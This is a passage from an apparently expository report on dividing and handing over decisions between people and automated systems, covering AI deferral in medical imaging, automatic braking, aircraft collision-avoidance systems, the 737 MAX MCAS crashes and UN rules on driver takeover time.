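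All of these results come from simulations on past cases. The simulations assume that clinicians would have made the same decisions if they had known that an AI had declined to decide.

### Research since 2025

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a rule that can leave a case to the AI, send it to a human, or send it to a human together with the AI's advice. The test used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI 92.3%. A rule that chose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding the option of a radiologist with AI advice raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human.

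The gain is surprisingly large for an option that is barely better than the others on average, and the result needs replication. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists into a single reader because different radiologists had read different images. Their best rule did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings, such as a fracture, was in question. If the result holds up, a hospital might get most of the benefit from a list of who should decide on each finding.

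*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to send uncertain cases to people along with its prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. People gave the prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident.

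Deferral has also been tested outside simulation, in breast screening. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of mammograms, and both cancer detection and recalls rose by about 15%.

### Cases that only an expert can tell apart

A deferral rule compares the human with one particular AI, so a better AI could make it obsolete. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for cases in which the human adds something that no available algorithm can. Their earlier ExpertTest compared patients with matching records, but no two X-rays match. The newer method instead groups cases that look alike to every algorithm in a chosen set. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the set,

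|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ *α*

Here *X* is the data on a patient, *Y* is the true outcome and *α* is a small tolerance. The condition means that within the group, no algorithm's output tends to be noticeably higher for patients who have the disease than for those who don't. One then checks whether the expert's judgments vary with the outcome in that group. If so, she knows or sees something that the algorithms don't use.

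For some groups of patients, the algorithms can do little better than give everyone the same answer. Any ability the expert has to tell those patients apart is then an advantage over all of the algorithms, which is the best argument for leaving authority with a human in particular cases. For other patients, switching to another algorithm might make up for the loss of the expert's judgment.

Alur and colleagues tried this with eight leading algorithms that checked 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Across all 500, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in one group of 148 X-rays, every algorithm reported the condition in every patient, while the radiologists correctly cleared some of the healthy ones. In this group, all three radiologists scored higher than all eight algorithms on a measure of how closely answers matched the truth.

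Counting errors gives a less flattering picture. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not:

| Who decides | Missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the algorithms | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 34 | 41 |

At two points of error per reading, 148 readings count as about three errors, so none of the radiologists passes the basic rule. If misses are worse than false alarms, they fall further short. The radiologists clearly had information that the algorithms lacked, but not enough to justify giving them the decision.

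The first radiologist's judgment could still be useful, because 79% of the patients she reported as having the condition had it, compared with 49% of those she cleared. A hospital could order another test for the patients she cleared. Alur and colleagues point out that these radiologists saw only the X-ray, so a doctor who can examine the patient might add much more. The method is therefore good for finding cases in which a human might deserve authority, but the hospital should then check that that person's decisions reduce the expected loss.

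### How people respond when the AI defers

Most tests of deferral systems reuse decisions people made before any such system existed. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) criticises an earlier evaluation for using decisions from people who did not know they were part of a human-AI team.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters. They asked 259 US clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. Some clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every cause. For others, the system hid predictions that were likely to be wrong and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table gives results for the causes on which the AI was mostly wrong.

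| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the AI gave no output about a disease, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though the researchers had made them confirm that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and two points among those who had. This suggests training might help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

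The AI in this study withheld only part of its answer, and doctors may react differently when they receive a case with no AI output at all. A hospital should still measure doctors' error rates on deferred cases after the system starts. In the scan example, doctors should decide on implant scans only while their error rate on them stays below 18%. If a steady supply of difficult scans raised that rate from 12% to 19%, the AI should decide on implant scans as well.

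### Tired readers and limited staff

Human accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their system adjusts its rule for deferring cases to the expert based on how far into the session a case comes and whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases.

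They tested it on photographs of everyday objects, with simulated experts whose accuracy changed as three real people's did. For the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system raised the team's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was similar when they replayed that person's real answers. Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue, and removing all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A hospital might therefore gain a good deal just by varying the rule with the time of day, though nobody has tested this system with working clinicians.

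Such a system can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending cases because she is tired, it can't detect when she recovers and may never resume. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check whether her accuracy has improved.

Limited staff change the rule for assigning cases. If the hospital's doctors can read only 1,000 of the 1,500 implant scans, the AI has to decide the other 500 and makes 40 more errors than the doctors would have. One more reading would then prevent an average of 0.08 errors, so the hospital's minimum of 0.02 errors prevented per reading is too low. If there are several types of difficult scan, the hospital should give doctors those on which they have the largest advantage over the AI until their time runs out. A fixed confidence threshold can't do this, and a new scanner that made the AI less confident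 could send doctors more scans than they can read.

### Misleading scores and unfamiliar cases

An AI that reports 95% confidence on implant scans but is right on only 80% of them will keep cases it should defer. CoDoC partly solves this by learning how often the AI has been right at each score. But suppose the AI gives routine and implant scans the same score. Across the 6,500 scans, the AI is wrong 6.9% of the time and doctors 8.9%, so a rule based only on the score leaves all of them to the AI, even though doctors do better on the implant scans. Adjusting the score can't separate the two groups, but a rule that also uses implant status could send the implant scans to doctors.

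Even a well-tuned rule can fail on patients unlike those it learned from. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography AI on a US population it had not trained on, its accuracy dropped. After learning from as few as 40 local cases with known outcomes, CoDoC still did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. A hospital with a new scanner or a new disease has no such cases yet, and its AI may be wrong even when it reports high confidence. Sending clearly unfamiliar cases to a clinician at first is sensible, because she can ask questions and order tests. She may not do better than the AI, so the hospital should check her results as they come in.

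### When clinicians overrule the assignment

Doctors may also insist on deciding cases that the rule gave to the AI. If they took back 1,000 routine scans at random, they would make 80 errors where the AI would have made 30. Those 50 extra errors would cancel more than 40% of the benefit of deferral.

Alur and colleagues consider a similar problem, in which one doctor ignores the AI for patients with high blood pressure and another ignores it for patients over 65. They show how to build a predictor that is close to the best available for the cases where each doctor follows it, as long as the doctors' habits of ignoring it are fairly simple. If doctors ignore the AI in arbitrary ways, only a perfect predictor would be good enough. Their method protects the quality of the AI's advice where doctors follow it, but it doesn't prevent harmful overrides.

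There are still reasons to let doctors take cases back. Mou and colleagues argue that experts should remain able to override their system, because the system takes over more cases when it rates the expert as unreliable, and that rating may be wrong. Among a hundred scans that seem routine, a doctor may also recognise the one that isn't. The hospital can record each case that doctors take back, along with what the AI would have decided, and compare the error rates. By the basic rule, taking cases back is worthwhile only if the doctors' error rate on those cases is more than two percentage points below the AI's.

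## When a machine may take control without asking

A deferral rule sets who decides before a case begins. But a driver or pilot can become unfit to decide within a second or two, by looking away or fainting, and there may be no time to ask for consent. A machine-initiated transfer is a handover that the machine starts on its own judgment, without waiting for consent. It can protect people from a lapse that nobody could have predicted, but it can also take control from someone who was right.

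### A needed action that the driver has not taken

In the first of the two cases that Inagaki and Sheridan analyse, a distracted driver doesn't react when the car ahead brakes hard. The computer judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If it finds danger, it checks whether the driver is braking. It steps in only if she isn't, either by sounding a warning or by applying the brakes itself.

Let U be a situation that really is unsafe and S a safe one, and let A be a driver who is acting and NA one who is not. Quotation marks show what the computer concludes, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises an unsafe situation. If its two judgments fail independently, a warning prevents the accident with probability

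P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(response to warning)

Suppose a car's computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 98% of inactive drivers, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. Warnings would then prevent 65% of the accidents, while automatic braking would prevent 93% because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. Whatever the percentages, automatic braking prevents more accidents than warnings unless every driver responds to every warning in time.

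The computer can also intervene when it shouldn't. If the driver is already braking, the computer may fail to detect this and intervene anyway, with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). This should be rare, because a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the brake. At worst, the braking feels a little too strong. False alarms in safe traffic, with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), are more serious. They are equally frequent whether the computer warns or brakes, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a false warning only annoys the driver.

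These formulas give the chance of a mistake in each situation, but not how often each situation arises, and safe situations are far more common. Suppose there are 10,000 safe situations for every emergency with an inattentive driver, and the computer wrongly detects danger in one in 1,000 of them. It then brakes unnecessarily 9.8 times per emergency. In each emergency, braking prevents 0.28 more accidents on average than warning does. Automatic braking is therefore the better choice only if an accident is at least 35 times as bad as unnecessary braking. If the computer wrongly detected danger in one safe situation in 100, an accident would have to be at least 350 times as bad.

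The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting until it has more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, so a computer that brakes can wait longer than one that warns. The longer wait partly makes up for the greater harm of braking by mistake, compared with giving a false warning.

### A harmful action that the driver is about to take

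In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The computer monitors the driver for signs that she intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. If it isn't, the computer can warn her or resist the manoeuvre. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but she can still turn it by applying more force. She can't override hard protection, because the car ignores her steering for a while.

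The table assumes that the computer detects 90% of intended lane changes and recognises 95% of unsafe ones. It also assumes that 70% of drivers give up the manoeuvre after a warning and 80% after feeling the wheel stiffen.

| Response | Accidents prevented | Effect on a driver whose lane change was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60% | annoyance |
| Soft protection | 68% | has to steer harder |
| Hard protection | 86% | can't change lanes |

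All three responses obstruct safe lane changes equally often, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). Inagaki and Sheridan expect this error to be hard to reduce because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and drivers of different skill disagree about which gaps are safe. The computer may also misread the driver's intention, since it has to infer a lane change before she turns the wheel. A mistaken warning would annoy her, but she might never notice mistaken protection, because she would feel the resistance only if she steered.

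Hard protection can have worse consequences than a missed lane change. If the driver is swerving around a child whom the sensors have not detected, blocking her could be fatal. Soft protection helps in such cases only if drivers override it more often when the computer is wrong than when it is right. The doctors' overrides also depended on this ability to tell when the computer was wrong.

In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, where the computer never made a mistake, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. This was despite hard protection preventing more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. They conclude that machine-initiated transfers are necessary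 to prevent some accidents, and that designers should often include a way for the human to take back control. Soft protection allows this, and they suggest that drivers should also be able to override mistaken emergency braking.

Another objection is that drivers will stop paying attention if they know the car will save them. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) reports that Japanese regulators had this concern about emergency braking, so manufacturers designed the systems of the time to soften collisions rather than avoid them. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on such a system, because it works for only a few seconds, which is too short to do anything useful with the attention saved. A driver would also have no time to correct it if it failed. But a driver who expects the car to brake could look at her phone throughout the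 journey, so the temptation isn't limited to those few seconds. His argument is theoretical, and only data on how drivers behave over months could settle the question.

### What sets off a transfer

Designers have four main kinds of trigger to choose from, and each can fire for an innocent reason.

| Trigger | Example | Possible false trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | an aircraft is heading for the ground | a normal landing |
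| Measured performance | a car keeps drifting across its lane | the driver is avoiding potholes |
| Bodily signs of fatigue or overload | a driver's eyelids are drooping | she is squinting into the sun |
| Model of the operator | mirror glances suggest a lane change | she is checking on a cyclist |

A critical-event trigger doesn't require the machine to guess anyone's state of mind, but it can still fire far too often. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA software that takes control of a light aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. The software protected the aircraft in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated scenarios. The researchers also ran it on position data from more than 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in California. In 34% of those flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least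 once.

That rate is worse than it sounds because fatal accidents are rare. Light aircraft in the United States have roughly one per 100,000 flight hours, and Hook and colleagues estimate that protection against ground collisions might prevent up to a quarter of these, or one per 400,000 hours. The 8,000 flights lasted a little over 3,000 hours, so at the same rate the system would take over needlessly on about 360,000 flights for every fatal accident it prevented. If a needless takeover caused a fatal crash on even one of those flights, the system would prevent no deaths on balance.

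Most of the needless takeovers would have happened near airports, where pilots fly low on purpose. The software already had some suppression near runways, but improving it could remove many of the false triggers. Some came from practice landings and emergency training, and others from errors in the recorded altitude. Hook and colleagues also had to estimate the bank angle and other details missing from the position data.

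Measuring performance has the opposite weakness, because it may reveal a problem too late. A pilot who faints while the autopilot is flying makes no errors for the computer to measure. A system that models the operator can act earlier. The deferral system that Mou and colleagues tested did so by relying mainly on a person's usual pattern of fatigue. But it had a whole session to adjust, and such a pattern can't predict the moment a driver looks away.

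Bodily signs can mislead even when the detector is good. Suppose a camera detects drowsiness in 90% of the minutes when a driver is drowsy and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. If she is drowsy 1% of the time, then in 10,000 minutes the camera reports drowsiness correctly in 90 and wrongly in 495, so about 85% of its reports are false. That may be acceptable for suggesting a break, but not for taking the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan's rule avoids much of this problem by requiring both a dangerous situation and a driver who isn't responding to it.

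### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or concentrate so closely on a target that they fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to undamaged aircraft hitting the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service with the US Air Force in 2014, works as follows:

1. The computer continuously compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain.
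2. It works out whether the aircraft could still escape by pulling up hard.
3. At the last moment when this would work, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. The pilot resumes control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, and can override the system at any point.

The long wait in step 3 is deliberate. FAA VAIL Project, which explains how such systems are designed, makes "Do No Harm" the most important requirement, meaning that the system must not make flying less safe. Air Combat Command likewise specifies that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. An alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up earlier, so one who hasn't by the last moment probably hasn't noticed the danger or can't respond. The computer can therefore identify an incapacitated pilot fairly reliably without measuring anything about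 the pilot. By then, it is also too late for a warning to work.

In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled his F-16 upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself. According to Air Force Magazine, the system's first save came during a steep strafing attack, a split second before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

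Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count may be out of date, because the company's own web page, parts of which date from about 2019, gives the same figures. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lockheed Martin and AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped to develop the system, both have an interest in its success, and a count of saves leaves out needless takeovers and any harm they did. The saves are still unusually good evidence that transferring control helped, because an unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft would almost certainly have died without the system. The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install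 Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The light-aircraft version can't wait as long as the fighter version. A Cessna climbs slowly and can't withstand as hard a pull-up, so its computer has to act while an alert pilot may still be planning to turn away. Hook and colleagues also found that most of the simulated takeovers left a comfortable gap above the terrain, which suggests that the software could wait somewhat longer. But waiting longer would leave less room for errors in the map or the predicted path.

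### Collision advisories that outrank the controller

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that takes authority away from the air traffic controller but leaves pilots to carry out its decisions. It uses signals from other aircraft to detect a possible collision and first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft receive advisories, the two systems coordinate so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend. According to IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, pilots should respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if the advisory becomes stronger or reverses. Once the system announces that the conflict is over, pilots return to the controller's instructions.

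Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew received conflicting instructions. A controller told a Russian airliner to descend, and seconds later its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the crew to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo jet on a crossing path followed their own TCAS and also descended. International rules had not made clear enough which instruction took priority, and regulators later clarified that pilots must follow the TCAS advisory. BAZL's *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator, tells pilots to do so immediately, even if the advisory contradicts air traffic control.

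The rule makes sense even though controllers see more of the surrounding traffic. The controller at Überlingen did not know what the advisories were. A pilot who disobeys an advisory, even for reasons that look sound from her cockpit, can also put the other aircraft at risk, because its crew is relying on her to move the opposite way.

Many pilots still don't comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 advisories in 12 months of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Compliance depended on the type of advisory and the method of assessment, and in the worst cases pilots responded correctly only about a third of the time. According to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, the study found that pilots followed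 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

Those percentages probably make pilots look worse than they are. One of the study's methods checked the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot in level flight who reacts within the permitted five seconds and accelerates at the standard rate may need another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual descent speed of 1,500 feet per minute, so she could narrowly fail the test despite responding correctly. If she had been climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, she could need 11.2 seconds in total. Some aircraft recorded as moving the wrong way may therefore have still been changing direction. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for this, and still concluded that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. Even 12 seconds after the advisory, pilots were not following almost a third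 of advisories correctly, and the share of excessive reactions had doubled.

These overrides seem to do harm. The vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point increased when pilots followed the advisory and decreased when they didn't. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would give, because pilots who ignored advisories may have faced different situations from those who followed them. Some of the samples were also small.

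In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed* found that pilots had not followed 15% of collision-avoidance advisories and had done the opposite in 6%. The most common reason, in 45% of the cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, so a sighting may not justify an override even though it seems like the kind of extra information that would. FlightGlobal reports that IFALPA has warned crews not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one on the collision-avoidance display.

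TCAS usually leaves the flying to the pilot, so its success depends on how the pilot responds, as a warning's does in Inagaki and Sheridan's model. IFALPA describes an autopilot mode on the Airbus A380 that can remove this dependence by flying the TCAS advisory automatically and then returning to the previously selected altitude. The mode should prevent pilots from overreacting or manoeuvring opposite to the advisory, but they can still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

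### Landing for an incapacitated pilot

A fighter's automatic pull-up lasts seconds, but emergency autoland, which Garmin introduced on small aircraft in 2020, can fly the rest of the journey if the pilot cannot take control back, for example after a heart attack. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, remaining fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it.

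The system's first reported use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and landed itself near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. According to the operator, they chose to leave the system engaged because of the icing, the mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure. The landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail. Unlike the unconscious F-16 pilot, these pilots might have landed safely themselves, so it isn't clear that the system saved their lives.

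### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automation that takes control on a false reading can kill people whose judgment was sound. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight soon after take-off. The captain corrected the tail setting more than 20 times, but each time MCAS could start again about five seconds after he stopped. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false sensor reading led to a similar crash on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

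The pilots could overrule MCAS with two switches that cut off the electric motor that moved the tail. A different Lion Air crew had used them to land the same aircraft safely the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its safety assessment assumed that crews would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, even though a faulty sensor also set off several other alarms. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail enough with the manual wheel. After the electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, later included assumptions about flight crews and pilot response time among the main topics of its review of flight-deck design.

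MCAS also had an override control, so the successful systems differ from it more in what happens when they activate by mistake. If the F-16's system activates needlessly, it usually sends the aircraft up. A needless autoland ends at an airport. When MCAS activated needlessly after take-off, it pushed the aircraft towards the ground with little height to spare.

MCAS also acted while capable pilots still had time to fly the aircraft themselves, and it kept intervening despite their corrections. Under Inagaki and Sheridan's rule for a missing action, the computer does not intervene if it detects that the human is responding properly. The F-16's system has a similar effect because it waits until an alert pilot would already have acted.

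The repeated activations made the sensor fault much more dangerous. A random false alarm will probably be gone at the next check, but a stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading every time, so MCAS could keep taking control on the same bad evidence. A designer who estimated the risk from a single false activation would have missed most of it.

Boeing's revised 737 MAX software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they disagree substantially. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail farther than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Pilots now train for an MCAS failure in a simulator before they fly the 737 MAX.

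## Carrying out the handover and the return

Even a well-justified transfer of authority can fail if the people involved don't know who is in charge. Every transfer, in either direction, needs a trigger, an announcement, the passing on of information, a confirmation, the change of authority, a check that the new decision-maker is acting, and a fallback in case any of these fails. The table uses the example of a hospital that hands its routine scans from doctors to an AI.

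| Step | What the doctors need to know | What the AI system needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | which scans the handover covers | the same definition of "routine" | a scan falls outside both lists |
| Announcement | when the handover begins | a start signal | a doctor on leave misses the message |
| Information | which facts the AI can't see | those facts, in a form it can use | a warning stays in a doctor's head |
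| Confirmation | that the AI can take the scan | a complete image and a passed self-check | everyone treats silence as consent |
| Change of authority | when to stop deciding | when its answer becomes final | both decide, or neither does |
| Check | that answers are coming out | a count of scans received and answered | the status light is green but the queue is stuck |
| Fallback | which scans come back, and how soon | a rule for when to stop | rejected scans wait where nobody looks |

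If both parties act as though they are in charge, they work against each other, as the Lion Air captain and MCAS did. A handover can also leave nobody in charge. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2015) describes a lane-keeping system that detects when the driver has almost stopped steering. It warns her and then switches off so that she has to steer, but if she is drowsy and misses the warning, nobody is steering.

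In July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 believed that the autothrottle was maintaining their speed on the approach to San Francisco, but the captain had inadvertently put it into a mode that did not. The aircraft became too slow and hit the seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

Inagaki considers a transfer from machine to human most dangerous when the machine decides on it, because the machine may let go before the human is ready. It should first confirm that the human has understood and agreed. He compares four messages that a car could give ten seconds before a situation it can't handle:

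- "I have switched off" may startle the driver into a mistake.
- "I am switching off now" gives her no time to prepare.
- "Take over in ten seconds, or press a button to refuse" leaves the car without a driver if she hesitates too long.
- "Can you take over in ten seconds?" is safe only if the car can do something sensible when she doesn't answer.

Inagaki offers these as hypotheses to test, but the third message shows why silence shouldn't count as consent.

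### Ten seconds to take over a car

The time budget is the time between the announcement of a transfer and the moment the new decision-maker must act. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets one for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The transfer back to the driver works as follows:

1. The car detects that it can't continue. It must react to an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, as soon as it detects it. Before a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, it must give notice early enough to stop in time if the driver doesn't respond.
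2. The car issues a "transition demand" and shuts off any film or game on its own screens. It keeps driving, though it may slow down.
3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger.
4. The driver takes over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. If she only takes hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that she is attentive, for instance from the direction of her gaze.
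5. If she doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². A severe fault allows it to start at once.
6. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until she has restarted the engine.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that braking rate. So unless it slows down earlier, it must announce a motorway exit more than half a kilometre ahead.

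Inagaki suggests that the car gain time by braking gently as soon as it detects the problem. At a steady 130 km/h, a driver would reach a problem 361 metres ahead in ten seconds. Braking at 1.5 m/s² would give her about 14 seconds, and she would arrive at 53 km/h.

Before the driver is needed, the car also has to monitor whether she could take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car starts to stop, which is tolerable only because the car can keep driving during that time.

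Other provisions reduce confusion over who is driving. When the system switches off, it must not drop into a more limited mode that still steers or controls the speed, which the driver might mistake for full automation. Switching it off takes a deliberate action, such as a double press, so the driver can't do it by accident. The car may delay handing over control while it brakes or swerves to avoid an imminent collision.

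### How well drivers take over

Most drivers take back control within ten seconds. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. They took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some took more than ten seconds, though perhaps only because they saw no reason to hurry.

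People can also take over quickly but perform badly. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' notice decided faster than drivers given seven, but generally drove worse. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Regulation 157 requires the system to check that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention, but she can do both well before she is driving normally. A hospital would make the same mistake if it treated a doctor's login as proof that she was ready to decide.

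### What the newer driving rules change

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part is a technical regulation that countries can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles under a shared treaty. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

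The new rules rely less on fixed tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, the March draft set no quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts depend more on safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria.

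Manufacturers may therefore have to justify their own time budgets instead of meeting a ten-second minimum. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation. This could allow longer budgets where drivers need them, but also makes safety depend more on how critically the authorities examine a manufacturer's evidence.

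The rules also cover vehicles that never need a human to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes these from systems with a "fallback user". Systems with a fallback user must check that the user is ready before transferring control, and must bring the car to a safe state if the user doesn't respond. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise these systems.

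### From human to machine

Most of this research concerns transfers from machine to human, and its reaction times don't apply to transfers from human to machine. Software doesn't need 35 seconds to stabilize, but it can't search its surroundings for missing facts as a person can, so it needs the right data at the start.

The need for confirmation does carry over. Under Regulation 157, the lane-keeping system is off whenever the driver starts the engine, and only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. Even then, it can turn on only if the road is suitable, the driver is available, the data recorder is working and the system has passed its self-check. Sidley reports that the newer draft requires immediate feedback on whether activation has succeeded. Without that feedback, a driver could let go of the wheel when the system had not turned on.

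In both the handover and the return, it also makes sense for the old decision-maker to continue until the new one is acting. A hospital could let doctors keep reading routine scans for a week while the AI's answers also arrive, with the doctors stopping only when the number of AI answers matches the number of their own readings.

Standards give much less attention to what the machine needs to know about people than to what people need to know about the machine. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards and research papers. Of these, 35 are about showing the system's status to people, but only five are about giving the machine information on people, such as their priorities. Another nine concern monitoring human performance. Experts interviewed for the paper also challenged the assumption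 that control flows mainly from human to robot. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a useful requirement that a system should show whether a person or the machine is supposed to do a given operation at a given time. In the hospital, each scan could have a line naming who decides it.

### What to pass on before an AI decides

Hospitals have a tested checklist, I-PASS, for handing patients from one doctor to another. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. The last column of the table shows the checklist adapted to an AI.

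| Element | Doctor to doctor | Doctor to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | how sick the patient is | how urgent the decision is and how harmful a miss would be |
| Patient summary | the history and the diagnosis so far | examination findings and medicines missing from the record |
| Action list | what remains to be done | pending tests that could change the answer |
| Contingency planning | what might go wrong and what to do then | conditions for sending the case back |
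| Synthesis | the receiver repeats the main points | the system lists the facts it used |

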